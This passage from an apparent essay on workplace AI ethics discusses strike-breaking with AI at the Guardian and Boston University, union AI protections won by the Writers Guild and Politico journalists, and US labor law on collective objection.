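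Judit also owes her colleagues some honesty. If they are deciding whether to sign, she shouldn't let them believe she works from scratch when she uses the drafts every evening. If she has found a way to finish by three o'clock, she should hesitate to boast about it to a manager who sets targets for everyone. These are small requests, and they apply to Péter as much as to someone who hates AI.

Colleagues need to talk before they can agree on anything, and AI may make them talk less. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment with imagined workplace situations, in which using AI for tasks made people less inclined to seek help from colleagues. The effect varied with the task and with whether others could see the AI use. The experiment measured intentions, and people may act differently in a real office. Still, a junior translator who asks a chatbot about a difficult clause instead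 of a colleague may never hear that everyone else's rate has fallen too.

### Doing the work of people on strike

Colleagues can ask much more of one another during a strike. The strikers have decided together to stop work, said what would end the dispute and given up pay to achieve it. Someone who keeps the work going weakens the strikers' position while they lose pay, and will probably share in anything they win.

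#### The Guardian's headlines

In December 2024 nearly 500 journalists at the Guardian and its sister paper, the Observer, went on strike against the sale of the Observer to Tortoise Media. It was the Guardian's first strike in more than 50 years, according to the BBC's *Guardian and Observer journalists go on strike*. Readers could still get a reduced website and newspaper. Vogt and Subasinghe, lawyers for international labour organisations, write that the strikers were puzzled by some "weird" headlines until they realised managers had generated them with AI.

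According to London Freelance Branch's *Reform needed at the Guardian*, Tom Davies, speaking for the journalists, called the tool Headline Helper and said that by using it, the company broke an agreement to consult staff and readers before introducing AI. Bucy (2026), in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, instead mentions tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bucy says managers allegedly also used them to describe photos for people with screen readers, and notes that management has disputed the details. The headlines probably didn't decide the dispute. Davies said the company had signed the sale by the end of the second day of strikes, with two more days to come, though the union later negotiated redundancy terms for staff who didn't want to move.

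#### Boston University's discussion classes

Graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in March 2024 for better pay and health cover. The Daily Free Press reported that on 27 March the dean of arts and sciences, Stan Sclaroff, emailed colleagues a list of ways to keep discussion classes going. One was to use generative AI to "give feedback or facilitate 'discussion' on readings or assignments". The graduates' union told Inside Higher Ed that it was extremely disappointed by the idea that AI could begin to substitute for its members' work. According to Government Technology, the university replied that the suggestion was one of about a dozen and that it didn't believe AI could replace teaching assistants.

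In a message published by Leiter Reports (2024), a philosopher at the university said the press had missed the more important issue, which was that the dean wanted staff to keep classes running by almost any method, including using workers from elsewhere. That seems right, since a professor weakens the strike in the same way whether she gives strikers' marking to a chatbot, a visiting lecturer or her husband.

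#### Is ordinary AI use like strike-breaking?

Strikebreaking means doing the work that strikers have stopped doing, with or without AI. Some people who object to AI compare its everyday use to crossing a picket line, but the comparison fails when the person using AI isn't doing the strikers' work. Suppose the agency's translators are on strike. Judit isn't breaking the strike if she stays at home and uses AI to translate letters for the tenants' charity. Péter, who hasn't used AI all week, breaks it when he goes in and translates the agency's manuals from scratch.

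The same distinction applies at the Guardian. In March 2026 it changed its policy to let journalists use AI for tasks such as suggesting image descriptions, with human oversight and a senior editor's permission, as Bucy reports. A journalist who does this on a normal working day isn't betraying anyone, but doing it during the strike would have helped management publish the website without her colleagues.

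Using AI before anyone has called a strike doesn't make Judit a strike-breaker. Nobody has asked her to stop, no colleague is losing pay for her benefit, and no employer could end the matter by agreeing to a demand. But her use could still weaken a later strike. If the drafts get good enough for the agency to send out after a quick check, a walkout will hurt the agency less, and every correction Judit makes may help to improve the system. This is a real concern about bargaining power, and it applies most to a worker who helps to train or test a replacement.

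People can even help break a strike without knowing it. Shortly before the Guardian strike, the head of the AI company Perplexity offered his services to the New York Times while its technology staff were on strike, though he later said he meant technical support, not replacing anyone. Data Leverage's *Perplexity CEO's Interaction with Striking New York Times Workers* describes a hypothetical AI company that removes all the newspaper's articles from its model before offering to cover for the strikers. The model would still work well because of articles from other newspapers, whose journalists would have been "conscripted into scabbing", or forced to help break the strike. Those journalists wouldn't be to blame, since nobody asked them, and if anything they would have a further complaint about the use of their work.

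The law hasn't settled how to treat employers who replace strikers with AI. The International Labour Organization's committee on freedom of association has long held that hiring people to replace strikers seriously violates that freedom, except in essential services and acute national crises. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that replacing strikers with AI should also count as a violation, but the committee hasn't yet considered a case. American law lets employers replace people who strike over pay or conditions, and sometimes refuse to take them back straight away. It is unclear whether an employer could also refuse because AI now does the job.

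The duty to support a strike has limits. Judit should still translate the hospital patient's medication instructions during a strike, and a sensible union would agree to that in advance. If her colleagues went on strike to keep foreign translators out of the agency, she would have no duty to support them.

### What unions have won

The best-known agreement on AI came from a strike by 11,500 American film and television writers. Members of the Writers Guild of America ratified a new contract after 148 days, according to New Labor Forum's *How the U.S. Labor Movement Is Confronting AI*. The guild had wanted studios to accept a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using its output as source material, and training it on members' work, the law firm McGuireWoods reports.

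The guild got much of this. Under the 2023 terms, which it sets out in *Know Your Rights*, AI isn't a writer and its output isn't literary material. Studios must tell writers if any material they give them comes from AI. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require it. The guild didn't win a ban on AI training, and only reserved the right to argue that training is unlawful.

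The rule on pay is the most relevant to translators. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to improve, it can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer. Judit's agency, by contrast, provides an AI draft and pays the lower rate for post-editing. If translators had the writers' rule, the agency couldn't pay a lower page rate by generating the draft first. In the two-freelancer example, a rule like this would stop the client from cutting its rates when both adopt AI.

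The Writers Guild's latest contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license members' work to train a commercial AI system. According to WGA's summary, the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. This doesn't guarantee writers any money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI. The guild's main concern this time was its health fund, and 90% of those who voted approved the contract, as WGA (2026) reported.

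#### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

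The company then launched two tools without notice. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other wrote policy reports for subscribers. According to *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025), Politico argued that the contract didn't cover tools built by its technology and business staff. It also said at first that the summaries were only transcripts and didn't affect reporters' jobs, since reporters don't transcribe.

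The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. He found that the company had broken the contract over both tools and had published factual errors without human editing, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). After months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report writer and not to bring back the summaries. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* calls this a resounding final victory.

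The journalists clearly won, but on fairly narrow grounds. They didn't have to show that anyone had lost a job because of the tools, and the arbitrator didn't rule that Politico could never use AI to write. A more accurate tool, with an editor checking its output and 60 days' notice, might have been allowed under the same contract. The ruling also took more than a year and came long after the convention had ended. But individual journalists would have achieved nothing by refusing to use the tools, because they weren't the ones operating them.

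#### What a contract doesn't cover

Reporters' protections at McClatchy's newspapers depend heavily on whether they have a union contract. At the *Sacramento Bee*, where the union ratified AI terms in February 2026, reporters keep their names off stories that the company's AI tool has repackaged. At the *Centre Daily Times*, which has no union, the same kind of story carries the reporter's name. A company policy could offer similar protection, but Bryan Clark of the Idaho union told CJR that managers "can change it anytime they like". Managers see that flexibility as an advantage. Shortly after ProPublica's staff held a one-day strike, partly over AI, its chief product officer told CJR that it was too soon to make promises about AI in a contract lasting several years.

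Contracts also tend to protect people who already have jobs. Some newsroom agreements bar the employer from using AI to displace staff, and others require higher severance pay if it does, according to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. Neither provision would help much with what the clerical workers' union at Yale calls "passive automation". The union says the university is using AI to shrink its workforce without mass layoffs (*Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, Deminne, 2026). The union is a party to the dispute, but its account fits the American payroll data. To protect future hires, a union has to bargain over vacancies and trainee posts as well as dismissals.

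Unions don't all want the same thing, either. Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that building unions are already benefiting from the data-centre boom. In *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?*, Arnet (2026) asks whether an electrician with a well-paid job at a data centre should care about software developers who are losing theirs. She has little reason to if a union exists only to improve its own members' conditions, but a strong reason if all wage earners share one struggle. Arnet adds that office workers weren't always much help when machines threatened manual jobs.

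### When American law protects workers who object together

If Judit's agency were American, she might be safer raising her concerns jointly with colleagues than alone. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer can't lawfully sack or threaten them for it. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, although they had no union and hadn't made a specific demand beforehand.

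Three translators who ask their manager to stop AI from cutting page rates therefore have a strong claim to protection under the Act. Judit is usually protected too if she emails her colleagues to suggest a joint complaint, but generally not if she complains only about her own workload. Complaints about jobs, pay, targets or workloads plainly concern working conditions, while a petition solely about data centres' water use would have a weaker claim.

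The Act doesn't cover many of the people in these examples, including freelancers, supervisors such as the department head, and public employees such as David Durman, who works for a state university. Some states protect public employees under their own laws. The Act also doesn't make employers agree to anything. They have to negotiate only with a recognised union, and Reiber notes that they don't have to bargain over workplace technology itself, though they generally must bargain over its effects on jobs and pay.

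Under American law, openly refusing a task together is generally riskier than walking out, though it seems the more moderate protest. Suppose ten translators stay at their desks on full pay but refuse to open the AI drafts their agency has ordered them to use. The law generally doesn't protect employees who choose which of their duties to perform, so the agency could probably discipline them. If the same ten walked out altogether, the law would usually protect them from dismissal, unless their contract banned strikes, but the agency could hire permanent replacements. If the agency only offered the drafts, this problem wouldn't arise, because the translators could all decline them.

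### Does refusing alone help a campaign?

Workers don't have to refuse AI themselves to benefit from much of what unions have won, or to help win it. The Writers Guild's contract protects writers who use ChatGPT with their studio's consent as well as those who never would, and both could vote for it. If Judit's colleagues are demanding that the agency keep two trainee posts, her signature counts just as much whether or not she uses the drafts.

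Refusal becomes a distraction when refusers treat it as a test of loyalty. If 90 of the agency's 100 translators use the drafts, a campaign only for abstainers has at most ten members. Some of the other 90 dislike the drafts, fear for their jobs and would sign a demand for better rates, but not if the first meeting is about whether they are disloyal. Translators who use the drafts also know how much time the drafts save, and a union needs that information before it can ask for a share of the savings.

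Boycotts are also hard to organise at work because people can lose a bonus or a job for refusing a tool that their manager expects them to use. The New World's *Rats in a sack* quotes a historian who supports QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, as saying that the most effective consumer boycotts have been "narrow" and "easy". Cancelling a subscription takes a minute, so far more people will do that than refuse a tool at work.

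Judit's refusal can still help if other people know about it and she links it to something they can join. Refusing looks less odd to a new translator who sees that at least one respected colleague works from scratch. Refusers also keep up the skills that all the translators would need if they collectively stopped using the drafts. If an agency's translators can no longer work without the drafts, it has little reason to fear a threat to stop using them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who abstain are more likely to join a campaign, or whether their example brings in others.

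But refusing also takes time. If the drafts let Judit do a 40-hour week's work in a little over 36 hours, and her manager lets her leave early, refusing them takes about three and a half hours of her time a week. She could spend those hours finding 41 people to sign the pledge, or persuading her colleagues to ask for a 36-hour week on full pay. If all 100 translators won that, the agency could produce as many pages as before without cutting a post. But it would save nothing on salaries, so it would probably object that rivals who cut staff could charge less. To meet that objection, the translators would need an agreement that also covered the rivals, like the one the Writers Guild has with the major studios, and organizing that would take Judit many more hours.
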